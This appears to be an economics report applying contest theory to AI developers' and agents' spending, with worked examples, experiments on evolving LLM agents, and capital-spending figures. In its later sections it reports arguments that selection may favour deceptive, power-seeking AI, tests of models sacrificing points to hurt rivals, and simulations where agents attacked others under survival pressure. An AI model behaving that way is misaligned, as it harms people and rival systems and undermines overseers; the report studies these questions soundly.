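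Even a developer that loses money may be making other people better off. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50. On that basis, American users gain $172 billion a year beyond what they pay, while consumers worldwide paid the main developers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a gain of $183 billion as of July 2026, based on a later survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the total returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

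If most of the benefit goes to others, developers may spend too little, because they will turn down projects that cost more than they can collect. Caixin Global's commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that large models lack the network effects that gave older internet platforms their monopolies, so much of their value spills over into the rest of the economy and private companies invest too little. It also warns that American AI investment is no longer guided by the usual weighing of costs and benefits. Letting the prize grow in the model shows how both could be true.

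### A prize that grows with spending

Suppose the prize is V(S), where S is total spending by all the rivals. Each extra dollar enlarges the prize, but by less than the dollar before it. As in the earlier derivation, n − 1 rivals spend x each and a deviator spends y, so S = y + (n − 1)x. The deviator's lead over any one of the others is

$$D(y) = \big[p(y) - q(y)\big]\,V(S) - (y - x)$$

An extra dollar from the deviator costs it a dollar and widens the gap between its chance of winning, p, and each opponent's chance, q. It also enlarges V(S). But when everyone spends the same amount, p equals q, so the deviator and its opponents gain equally from the larger prize, and the deviator's lead doesn't change. The growth of the prize therefore drops out of the calculation. The wider gap is worth rV(S)/(nx), as before. Setting this equal to one dollar and replacing nx with S gives

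$$S_{ESS} = r\,V(S_{ESS})$$

This is the fixed-prize result with the enlarged prize in place of the original. Rivals still spend more than the prize is worth whenever r is above 1, provided they can reach this level of spending.

For r = 1, the result matches one in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002). In that paper's example, people put money or work into a jointly owned business and share its output in proportion to what they put in. At the stable level, the average return on a dollar has fallen to one dollar, so S = V(S). The title refers to each person behaving as if they were too small to affect the total. A self-interested person ignores how an extra contribution lowers other people's returns, and someone who follows the stable rule also ignores how it lowers the return on their own earlier contributions. *Evolutionary foundations of aggregate-taking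 behavior* (Possajennikov, 2003) showed that such behavior is often evolutionarily stable in small populations when payoffs depend only on a player's own choice and a total.

Rivals that acted as one company would stop spending when the last dollar enlarged the prize by exactly a dollar, which means V′(S) = 1. This is the *joint optimum*. In Nash equilibrium, each rival counts the share it takes from the others and its own slice of the growth:

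$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{r\,V(S)}{S} + \frac{V'(S)}{n} = 1$$

Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, proved that when r = 1, Nash spending always exceeds the level that maximizes the rivals' combined profit. At that level, a rival who spends slightly more barely changes the combined profit but gets a larger share of it. Every rival therefore has a reason to spend more.

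### An example with three rivals

Suppose V(S) = 20√S, three rivals compete, and r = 1.2. This example is original to this report, and its values are not estimates for any market. Chung used the same curve on a smaller scale, but only for the joint optimum and Nash equilibrium.

An extra dollar enlarges this prize by 10/√S, so the joint optimum is at √S = 10. The evolutionary condition is S = 24√S, which gives √S = 24. The Nash condition gives √S ≈ 19.3.

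| | Total spending | Prize | Combined profit | Profit per rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 100 | 200 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Nash equilibrium | 374 | 387 | 13 | 4.3 |
| ESS | 576 | 480 | −96 | −32 |

Evolutionarily stable spending produces a prize more than twice as large as the joint optimum, but leaves every rival with a loss. Raising total spending from the joint optimum of 100 to the evolutionarily stable level of 576 costs the rivals 476 and adds only 280 to the prize. A rival that quit would break even, but selection on relative success would still work against quitting, because the other two would then spend 384 on a prize of 392 and earn about 4 each.

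Chung measures dissipation by how much of the best possible combined profit the rivals lose, which is 87 percent in Nash equilibrium and 196 percent at the ESS. The usual measure, spending divided by the prize, is misleading here because it is 50 percent even at the joint optimum, where the rivals waste nothing.

The objection is stronger when the contest is less decisive. If r = 0.5, all three standards give total spending of 100. If r = 0.4, Nash spending falls to 75 and evolutionarily stable spending to 64, so the rivals spend too little even for their own collective good. At such a low r, a dollar spent by one rival takes little from the others and enlarges the prize, so it helps them more than it hurts them. Selection on relative success reduces spending further because it puts a rival that helps the others at a disadvantage. A developer that publishes research its competitors can use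 may be in this position.

Rivals may also lack the money to reach the stable level. Alós-Ferrer and Ania note that if the average return per dollar is still above a dollar when everyone has contributed all they can, the stable rule is to contribute everything. In the example, three rivals with budgets of 100 each would spend 300 on a prize of 346 and make a profit. Profits in a fast-growing market are weak evidence against the theory, because the rivals may not have reached the point where they would start losing money.

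### When rivalry shrinks the prize

Rivalry can also shrink the prize, most obviously by lowering prices. Suppose two developers sell the same AI service. Each unit costs $20 to provide, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two sell in total. The table leaves out spending on research and advertising.

| | Units sold | Price | Developers' combined profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
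| Joint optimum for developers | 40 | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Nash equilibrium | 53.3 | $46.70 | $1,422 | $1,422 |
| ESS | 80 | $20 | $0 | $3,200 |

At the ESS, each developer sells 40 units at cost. If one cut its sales to 30, the price would rise to $30 and that developer would earn $300. But its rival, still selling 40, would earn $400, so selection on relative success would favor the rival. As Alós-Ferrer and Ania recount, Schaffer found this result for two firms in 1989, and Fernando Vega-Redondo extended it to any number of firms in 1997. Here selection eliminates the developers' profit but produces the largest combined gain for developers and customers.

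*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in theory, imitation no longer leads reliably to competitive output if costs differ even slightly. In the paper's experiments, however, competitive output still predicted people's behavior well.

Customers don't gain from every kind of competition. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI model. In this model, stronger competition on quality always makes customers better off, but stronger price competition makes them worse off if computing and data preparation are cheap, because it leads the companies to offer lower quality.

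Spending can also shrink the prize without benefiting anyone. *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests* (Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak) gives the example of business partners who pay their lawyers out of the assets they are fighting over. Suppose each dollar of spending reduces a prize of 100 by 50 cents and r = 1.2. The evolutionary condition then gives total spending of 75, which shrinks the prize to 62.5. The rivals spend less than the 120 they would spend on a fixed prize, but they also destroy 37.5 of the prize. AI agents could do similar damage to a marketplace by sending so many long proposals that buyers leave.

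Damianov and colleagues find that rivals exert more effort than is jointly optimal, even when one has a head start, and whether effort enlarges or shrinks the prize. The weaker rival overspends more. When costs rise steeply with effort, unequal rivals can waste more than equal ones because the weaker one contributes too large a share of the total effort. Closely matched developers therefore tend to spend more but are not always the most wasteful.

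Some of the damage falls on people outside the contest. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) cite an estimate that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. In their model, competition reduces profit margins and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs. In a market of moderate size, this encourages them to use renewable power. In a very profitable market, both developers keep running the most demanding models even when some of the electricity comes from fossil fuels. The developers' prize doesn't include the harm from the resulting emissions.

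### Where the money goes

A developer's accounts show how much it spent, but society loses only part of that money. A dollar of spending can have four effects:

- It can use up resources, such as electricity or an engineer's time, merely to take share from a rival.
- It can transfer income to a chipmaker, a landowner or another supplier.
- It can buy something that keeps its value, such as a building or a power connection.
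- It can give users gains that the developer does not collect.

The same dollar can have several of these effects. A training run uses electricity whether or not it produces a useful model, but the electricity is a pure loss only if the run does nothing except move customers from one developer to another.

A chip purchase is largely a transfer at current prices. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its revenue after the direct cost of its products in the quarter to October 25, and earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia reports that $107.6 billion of that revenue came from data centers, so these figures mostly describe AI hardware. For every $100 that customers paid, about $25 covered direct costs, $56 became profit, and the remaining $19 or so went mainly to research, other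 expenses and taxes.

The whole $100 is a cost to the developer, but Nvidia's shareholders can still spend most of the $56. The chips also keep some value, because a developer that fails to win customers can rent them out or sell them, though that may not protect it in a downturn. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that forced sales of specialized AI hardware would cause losses in a bust. It puts over-investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or more if demand is less elastic.

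**A below-cost subscription** gives most of its benefit to users. Suppose a developer charges $20 a month for a service that costs $50 to provide, losing $30. A user who values the service at $60 gains $40, so the developer and user together are $10 better off. A user who values it at $35 gains only $15, so together they are $15 worse off. Waste occurs when users value the service at less than it costs to provide. In an older example from Chung, airlines competed for passengers with lavish service when American regulators controlled air fares. The passengers enjoyed the service, so the money was not entirely wasted.

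An advertising campaign uses up the time of the people who make it and transfers income to whoever sells the advertising space. It may make a brand better known, but if two developers' campaigns cancel each other out, neither gains customers. The main benefit to users is information. In a labor-market version of Frankel and Kartik's signaling model, workers' spending on signals helps employers invest more sensibly in each worker. The gain from better investment exceeds the spending if workers differ enough in ability. Similarly, an advertisement that shows a real difference between two models could save buyers from an expensive mistake, but buyers would learn little of use from it if the models are almost equally good.

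**An agent's extra computation** for a bid is usually the closest of the four to pure contest spending. Suppose ten agents compete for a job, and each raises its spending on its proposal from $2 to $4. If all the proposals improve equally, the extra $20 doesn't change any agent's chance of winning. Some of that money becomes profit for the companies that supply the computing, but the spending produces little of lasting value. The buyer benefits only if the extra computation helps it choose a better agent or produces work it can use.

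### Private loss and social gain

Rivals can overspend and still leave society better off. Suppose the prize again grows with total spending S, as V(S) = 20√S, and that for each dollar of revenue, users get u dollars of benefit beyond what they pay. If we ignore suppliers' profits and harm to outsiders, and assume that the revenue doesn't come at other industries' expense, society's gain is (1 + u)V(S) − S.

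| | Total spending | Rivals' profit | Society's gain if u = 0.5 | Society's gain if u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum for rivals | 100 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Nash equilibrium | 374 | 13 | 206 | 786 |
| ESS | 576 | −96 | 144 | 864 |

In the last row, the rivals lose 96 while society gains. At u = 0.5, however, society would gain more if the rivals spent less, while at u = 2 even the evolutionarily stable level of spending is not excessive. The threshold is u = 1.4, where the last dollar brings in 42 cents of revenue and gives users another 58 cents. If a quarter of all spending becomes profit for suppliers, the threshold falls to u = 0.8.

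Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures seem to put u far above that line, since $172 billion is about 12 times $14.2 billion. But the revenue figure leaves out business customers, and the survey asked about losing every AI tool, including those developers would have built with far less rivalry. Whether the last dollars were worth spending depends on how much they improved the tools, which the total gain doesn't measure.

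Some survey evidence suggests the extra gain is much smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access to AI. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more either, which may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user. Nguyen reports that total gains grew between March and July 2026 because more people used AI, while the average value per user fell slightly. That might mean newer models added little for most people, or that the latest users were less enthusiastic than earlier ones.

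The survey may also understate the gains, since 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500. But it does not count costs to outsiders, which would reduce the net gains.

Economic theory allows for both too much and too little investment. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, a company with a better product counts the customers it wins as a gain but ignores the profit its rival loses. Tjai, in *The Economics Behind the AI Boom*, applies this to AI and argues that frequent releases replace models before society has made full use of them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds conditions under which a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off. But its extension to two sectors that both use AI agents also includes a case in which more capacity would help.

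Establishing overdissipation would require following all the main competitors through at least one generation of models. Their combined revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, would have to be less than their spending on competition, minus the remaining value of their chips and buildings. A single year of losses would not be enough, because some of the spending pays off later. A combined profit would rule out overdissipation over that period, though the developers might still have spent more than was good for them.

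Showing a gain for society requires different evidence. Researchers could ask people how much they would need to be paid to use last year's models instead of the current ones, or to give up one developer's models while keeping the rest. Paying some participants to make the switch would give more reliable answers, because people don't always know in advance what they would accept. The answers would come much closer to measuring what the latest round of rivalry added. Researchers would then have to compare that gain, plus any benefits to businesses, with the resources the developers used up and the harm to outsiders.

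## Whether AI developers and agents are selected on relative or absolute returns

Even if the prize is fixed and the spending helps nobody else, selection leads rivals to overspend only if it rewards them for beating each other. Shareholders want profit and receive nothing from a competitor's losses. Users want a useful model, and a board that sees no profit ahead can sell the business or close it. If these people decide which developers survive, the spending rules with the highest absolute returns should spread, and total spending should stay near the Nash level.

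The option of leaving makes this objection stronger. Suppose three developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1.2, and two of them spend 40 each, the evolutionarily stable amount. The third loses 6.7 if it also spends 40 and about 2 if it spends 20, so it does best by leaving, although a developer with long cloud contracts, such as Anthropic, may have to keep paying after it leaves. If the third developer leaves, the other two each make a profit of 10, which matters to a board that wants to stay ahead of its rivals but not to one that cares only about its own money.

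### Between profit and lead

Most developers probably care about both absolute and relative returns. Suppose each one maximizes its own payoff minus λ times the average payoff of the others. At λ = 0 it cares only about its own payoff, and at λ = 1 only about its lead over that average.

As in the earlier derivation, an extra dollar raises a developer's chance of winning by $r(n-1)/(n^2x)$ and lowers each rival's by $r/(n^2x)$. The harm to rivals now counts λ times as much as the developer's own gain, so the combined effect is

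$$\frac{r(n-1)}{n^2x} + \lambda\,\frac{r}{n^2x} = \frac{r(n-1+\lambda)}{n^2x}$$

Multiplying by V, setting the result equal to one dollar and adding up the spending of all n rivals gives

$$\text{total spending} = \frac{rV(n-1+\lambda)}{n}$$

With three rivals, r = 1.2 and a prize of 100, total spending is 80 at λ = 0, 100 at λ = 0.5 and 120 at λ = 1. Total spending exceeds the prize when λ is greater than n/r − (n − 1). That threshold is 0.5 in this example and 0.33 for two rivals with r = 1.5. If r is 1 or less, the threshold is at least 1, so total spending never exceeds the prize, whatever the mix of the two motives. The solution holds for r up to n/(n − 1) at every value of λ.

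The weight λ can describe either what a developer's managers want or how the people who fund and copy developers judge them. In the second case, it is the same as the weight Ireland gives to direct opponents.

Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove that mutual spite is harmful in two-player contests with r = 1, for a wide range of cost functions. If both contestants put more weight on the other's failure, both spend more and their combined payoff falls. Neither can control what the other spends, so the extra weight only makes each want to win more, and each acts as if its own costs were lower. The result still holds when the contestants don't know which of two politicians will award the prize. Developers are in a similar position when they don't know which benchmark buyers will trust.

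Spite doesn't do this damage in every kind of competition. Milchtaich and Zahojay note that when two firms choose how much to produce, a little mutual altruism can hurt both and mutual spite can help both. They treat the weight λ as given, so their proof shows how much harm a particular λ does but not which λ will emerge.

### Which goals survive

Leininger let the weight λ evolve. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1. The first has λ = 0.5, so it maximizes its own profit minus half its rival's, and the second cares only about its own profit. In equilibrium the first spends 36 and earns 24, while the second spends 24 and earns 16. If both had cared only about their own profit, each would have earned 25.

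An investor who compares the company's 24 with the 25 would conclude that caring about the rival cost the company money, while one who compares it with the rival's 16 would conclude that the management is excellent. Selection depends on the first kind of comparison in large populations and on the second in a population of two, so the goal it favors depends on population size.

Leininger's calculations also suggest when owners who want profit would hire managers who want to win. If each of two owners chooses the goal for its manager that earns the owner the most, given the other's choice, both can choose the same goal only if it is plain self-interest. They can also choose different goals. For example, if one manager has λ = 1, the other owner earns the most with a manager who values a dollar earned by the rival at 33 cents. The aggressive company then earns 37.5 and the accommodating one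 12.5. Total spending in all of these outcomes is 50, the same as between two self-interested managers. One aggressive management team can therefore increase its company's share of the profit without raising total spending, provided that the rival's owner chooses an accommodating manager.

A rival gives way only if it knows or learns what kind of opponent it faces, and Leininger assumes that it does. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises another doubt, because two changes to models of this kind undermine the conclusion that selection can sustain goals involving other players' payoffs. However, these changes introduce strategies that are harder to learn and carry out, and that difficulty may affect which strategies survive.

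### What sets λ for a developer

Nobody seems to have measured λ for an AI developer. We can't infer it from total spending, because investors can produce the same total in several ways. The table shows three developers competing for revenue of 100 with r = 1.2.

| What each developer maximizes | Total spending | Each developer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Its profit | 80 | 6.7 |
| Its profit minus half the others' average | 100 | 0 |
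| Its lead over the others | 120 | −6.7 |
| Its profit, when investors also hand out 50 in proportion to market share | 120 | 10 |
| Its profit, when investors pay a third of its costs | 120 | 6.7 |

In the last two rows, the developers don't care about each other's losses, yet they spend as much as if they cared only about their lead. Reported losses don't show whether developers are selected on relative or absolute returns either, since those losses may be investments in later profits.

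**Funding that follows rank** can raise λ if it rewards a lead in profit. Suppose investors give a developer k dollars of extra funding for every dollar by which its profit exceeds its rivals' average. Then λ = k/(1 + k), so k = 1 gives λ = 0.5. If funding follows market share or benchmark scores, it acts as an additional prize instead. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) assumes that benchmark results determine funding and deployment, and that high-scoring models therefore leave more descendants. This assumption is plausible, but it is not a finding of the simulation.

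**Talent** matters in a similar way. If engineers prefer to work for the leader, a developer that loses one contest also enters the next one with a weaker team. Milchtaich and Zahojay give harm beyond the present contest as an example of why a rival's success could be worse than simply not winning. If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and each expects defeat to drive away staff worth 30, the effect on spending is the same as that of λ = 0.3. With r = 1.2, total spending would rise from 60 to 78.

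**Managers' pay** can set λ directly. If half of a bonus depends on the company's profit and half on its lead over its competitors, the manager has λ = 0.5. A board may have good reason to offer such a contract, because comparing the company with its competitors filters out luck that affects the whole industry. But the manager can also increase the bonus by lowering competitors' profits.

Survival depends on having money left, which is an absolute standard, but who runs out first depends on what the others do. In the earlier example, three rivals break even by spending 33.3 each until one raises its spending to 36. All three then lose money, but the one that spends more loses less than the others. If each starts with 10 in reserve, the higher spender has about 4 left after ten contests, and the other two are bankrupt.

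Under a bankruptcy rule, the other two could have survived by cutting their spending to 20. Each would then have earned about 5 per contest, although the biggest spender would have earned 14. Cutting their spending would not have saved them if investors always abandoned whichever developer came last.

Investors decide how much the bankruptcy rule matters. As long as they cover losses, a developer can keep using a strategy that never makes a profit. If they refuse to fund anyone who doesn't expect to break even, total spending can't exceed the prize, which is the same limit Sano's players reach when they refuse to copy a strategy that loses money. Investors who own shares in several developers might make λ negative. A fund with equal stakes in all three would want them to spend nothing on taking customers from each other.

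People react to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the opponent's previous choice had a large effect on what participants did next. Their own previous choice and the maximum private risk they faced had no significant effect. But someone who falls behind may take risks to avoid losing the prize, without caring whether the opponent is worse off. Cutting corners on safety also usually saves money, so the experiment provides little evidence about spending.

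### Twenty agents that never knew they were competing

The evidence on selection among AI agents is better. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) studied populations of 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

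Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. Its replacement got a rewritten version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. The agents did not know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory.

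Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also did ten runs of a neutral version, in which each round two randomly chosen agents left and any agent could be the parent of a replacement.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
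| Neutral version | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The changes in the neutral version weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that the rewriting itself favored longer, more careful answers. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore not be due to selection. The fall in the second market happened despite that tendency. Selection there favored short answers, and one surviving prompt told its agent to be "a silent calculator". Nothing rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so selecting for short answers also reduced accuracy.

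This experiment removed agents based on absolute returns and copied them based on relative returns. Bankrupt agents were removed, so an agent that covered its costs was safe even if the other 19 earned far more. To break even, an agent had to answer correctly 80 percent of the time in the market that fined mistakes, or use no more than 100 tokens in the market that charged for them. The top five earners were copied, so an agent could qualify while losing money if most of the others were doing worse. In the last round, the average agent made about 70 units in the first market but still lost about 60 in the second.

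The experiment can't show which of the two rules had more effect, and it can't test λ. No agent's spending affected another agent's earnings, so an agent could reach the top five only by earning more. There was no fixed prize to compete for, so there was no overdissipation. Selection cut the use of computing roughly in half in this setting, where computing had a price and spending took nothing from rivals.

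Charging agents for tokens also reduced the number of surviving lineages. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid for tokens, the entire final population descended from a single founder. On average, about five of the 20 founding lineages survived in the market with fines for mistakes, and about seven survived in the neutral version.

A version with a fixed prize could test the theory, but 20 agents would be too many, because stable spending would be only about 5 percent higher than Nash spending. With three separately evolving agents in each population and r = 1.2, the predicted total is 80 for Nash spending and 120 for stable spending. Researchers could copy the top earner in some populations. In others, they could keep a new prompt only if it earned more than the old prompt had earned before.

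Copying top performers doesn't always make agents less cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving, and the better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral version, in which survival didn't depend on score, so the models' habits in writing new strategies might explain the difference.

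### Do models give up points to hold a rival back?

Selection can only work on tendencies that some agents have. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models for something like envy: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

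In each game, a model chose one of four ways to give points to itself and another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. There were three games, with 896 conversations each.

The options in two of the games make it possible to work out which λ would lead to each choice.

| Option | Game 1: own points, other's points | Best choice if λ is | Game 2: own points, other's points | Best choice if λ is |
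|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | below 0.2 | 5, 7 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 4, 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 1, −1 | 1 (a tie) | 2, −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −3, −5 | above 1 | −1, −6 | above 0.75 |

A model that maximized only its own points would always choose A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the first game and kept choosing it in the second, which fits a λ between 0.2 and 0.67. In the contest with three rivals and r = 1.2, that range would give total spending of 88 to 107. In the second game, Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that reduced its own points and greatly reduced the other model's, which suggests a higher λ.

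These results are not reliable measurements of stable preferences. Claude explained its choice of B partly by saying that both models gained, although A would have given both of them more. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral's model the most cooperative of the eight, yet it reliably chose B in the first game too. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model matched an aggressive move by choosing an option that lost 3 points for itself and 4 for the other model. Retaliation can explain that choice, but no λ between 0 and 1 can, because another option would have given DeepSeek's model 4 points and a bigger lead.

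The published results are average scores on three scales and don't include the share of choices in which a model gave up points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe one of the scales as a measure of self-interest, but by their formula a model scores higher the more of its own points it gives up.

They also gave models questionnaires designed to measure envy in people. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it, but in the games it mostly weighed points. A model's statements about rivalry may therefore poorly predict what it would spend.

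Competition for rank doesn't have to turn hostile. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which language-model agents received no instructions about how to behave. When they had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of their actions even under moderate pressure. When all of them survived and competed only to reproduce, they never attacked. Unlike rivals for a fixed prize, an agent that needs partners has a reason not to harm the others.

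### Breeding or natural selection

Some researchers expect selection to make AI systems more ruthless. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection: they will differ from each other, their differences will affect how many copies survive, and new systems will inherit traits from old ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt whatever agents are most effective against their rivals, and he expects those agents to tend to deceive and seek power.

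Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Similarly, people decide which AI models to build, release and withdraw. Competition between companies doesn't change this if buyers and regulators reward safety. For example, airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and fought over resources.

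In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call these two situations the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In the breeder scenario people set the standard and control reproduction, while in the ecosystem scenario selection arises from an open environment. They think the danger has received too little attention. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that today's models have nothing of their own at stake, because a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a system has moved from one scenario to the other.

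Boudry and Friederich seem right about present systems. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) also describes human researchers as the environment that selects AI designs, through their intuitions, their choice of benchmarks and peer review. This doesn't refute the prediction about spending, which requires neither selfish machines nor blind selection. A breeder who always copies the agent that finished ahead is deliberately selecting on relative returns. Boudry and Friederich also point out that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, because people have bred fighting dogs.

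They argue that AI development is less like natural selection because developers borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. But this borrowing doesn't protect against overspending either, since copying a competitor's budget is one of the main ways high spending spreads in a contest. A breeder's foresight does help. Unlike blind selection, an operator can see that two agents are wasting money competing with each other and change the rule it uses to choose between them.

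In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, AI lineages depend on people to restore them after failures, and helping people slows a lineage's growth. If the benefits reach all lineages equally, selection works against the lineages that help. Selection favors helpfulness only if people prefer to restore helpful lineages and the lineages can't easily restore themselves. Restraint in a contest has the same problem. A developer that spends less leaves more profit for all its rivals, so restraint spreads only if customers, investors or regulators reward the developers that practice it.

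### Which rule is likely where

For **developers**, λ is probably above zero, because there are only a few frontier companies and investors compare them with each other. It is probably also well below 1, because investors eventually want their money back and can compare developers' returns with those available in other industries. With three developers and r = 1.2, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds 0.5, and we can't tell from the available evidence. The pressure to make a profit should be weakest while money is easy to raise, and grow once lenders and shareholders insist on repayment or dividends.

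Deployed agents should usually be selected on something close to absolute returns. A company that uses an agent to bid for work wants the agent to earn more than it costs, and can compare the agent's results with those of many others. In that case, two agents competing for a job worth 100 with r = 1.2 should spend about 60 in total.

The exception is an operator that counts wins and ignores costs, perhaps because a different department pays for the computing. Each agent's spending then rises until it reaches the budget limit. This is worse than selection on relative payoff, which subtracts what each agent spends. Operators can avoid this problem by charging each agent's computing to the same account as its earnings.

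**Training tournaments** are the most likely place for a fully relative standard. Suppose a developer pairs agents in the same contest and keeps whichever finishes with more credits. Each agent's success depends only on its lead over its opponent, so λ = 1 and stable spending is 120 per pair, regardless of how many agents take part. If the developer instead ranks a large pool of agents by their average credits over many opponents, stable spending is close to 60. Agents might carry habits from these tournaments into paid work, where their spending uses up real resources.

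Some automated improvement works without tournaments. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the changes that succeed. An agent that passes more tests doesn't lower the others' scores, so spite has no advantage. Lo and Zhao also prove that when the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only brings agents to that target faster. A developer that scores agents by their lead over other agents would therefore reach wasteful spending sooner if it tried more variants per generation.

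## What contest models say about actual AI spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. The money goes into data centers, chips and other equipment.

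| In billions of dollars | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |

The plans come from Fitzgerald and the cash figures from Wang Xinlin (王馨霖, 2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report earnings, three have negative free cash flow"). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other investments.

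A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a data center at once but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter. Its capital spending was 121 percent of the cash from its operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

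Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50 percent more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out certain costs, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.50. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. On its own adjusted measure, it made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion.

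The two developers' adjusted figures add up to a combined loss of about $8.4 billion for the quarter. The sum is rough because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. One quarter's loss at two developers is also far too little evidence to establish overdissipation.

The cloud companies' spending is even harder to read as contest spending, because they rent much of the new capacity to customers. Wang reports that third-quarter revenue rose 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) offers a simple condition for whether such spending pays. Writing i for the cost of capital, each year's revenue from AI has to satisfy

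$$\text{AI revenue} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{capital spending}}{L} + \text{running costs} + iK$$

where L is the number of years the equipment stays useful and K is the capital invested. Take $730 billion as one year's spending, treat all of it as AI spending, and assume a cost of capital of 8 percent. If the equipment lasts five years, it must earn about $204 billion a year on top of its running costs. If it lasts three years, it must earn about $302 billion.

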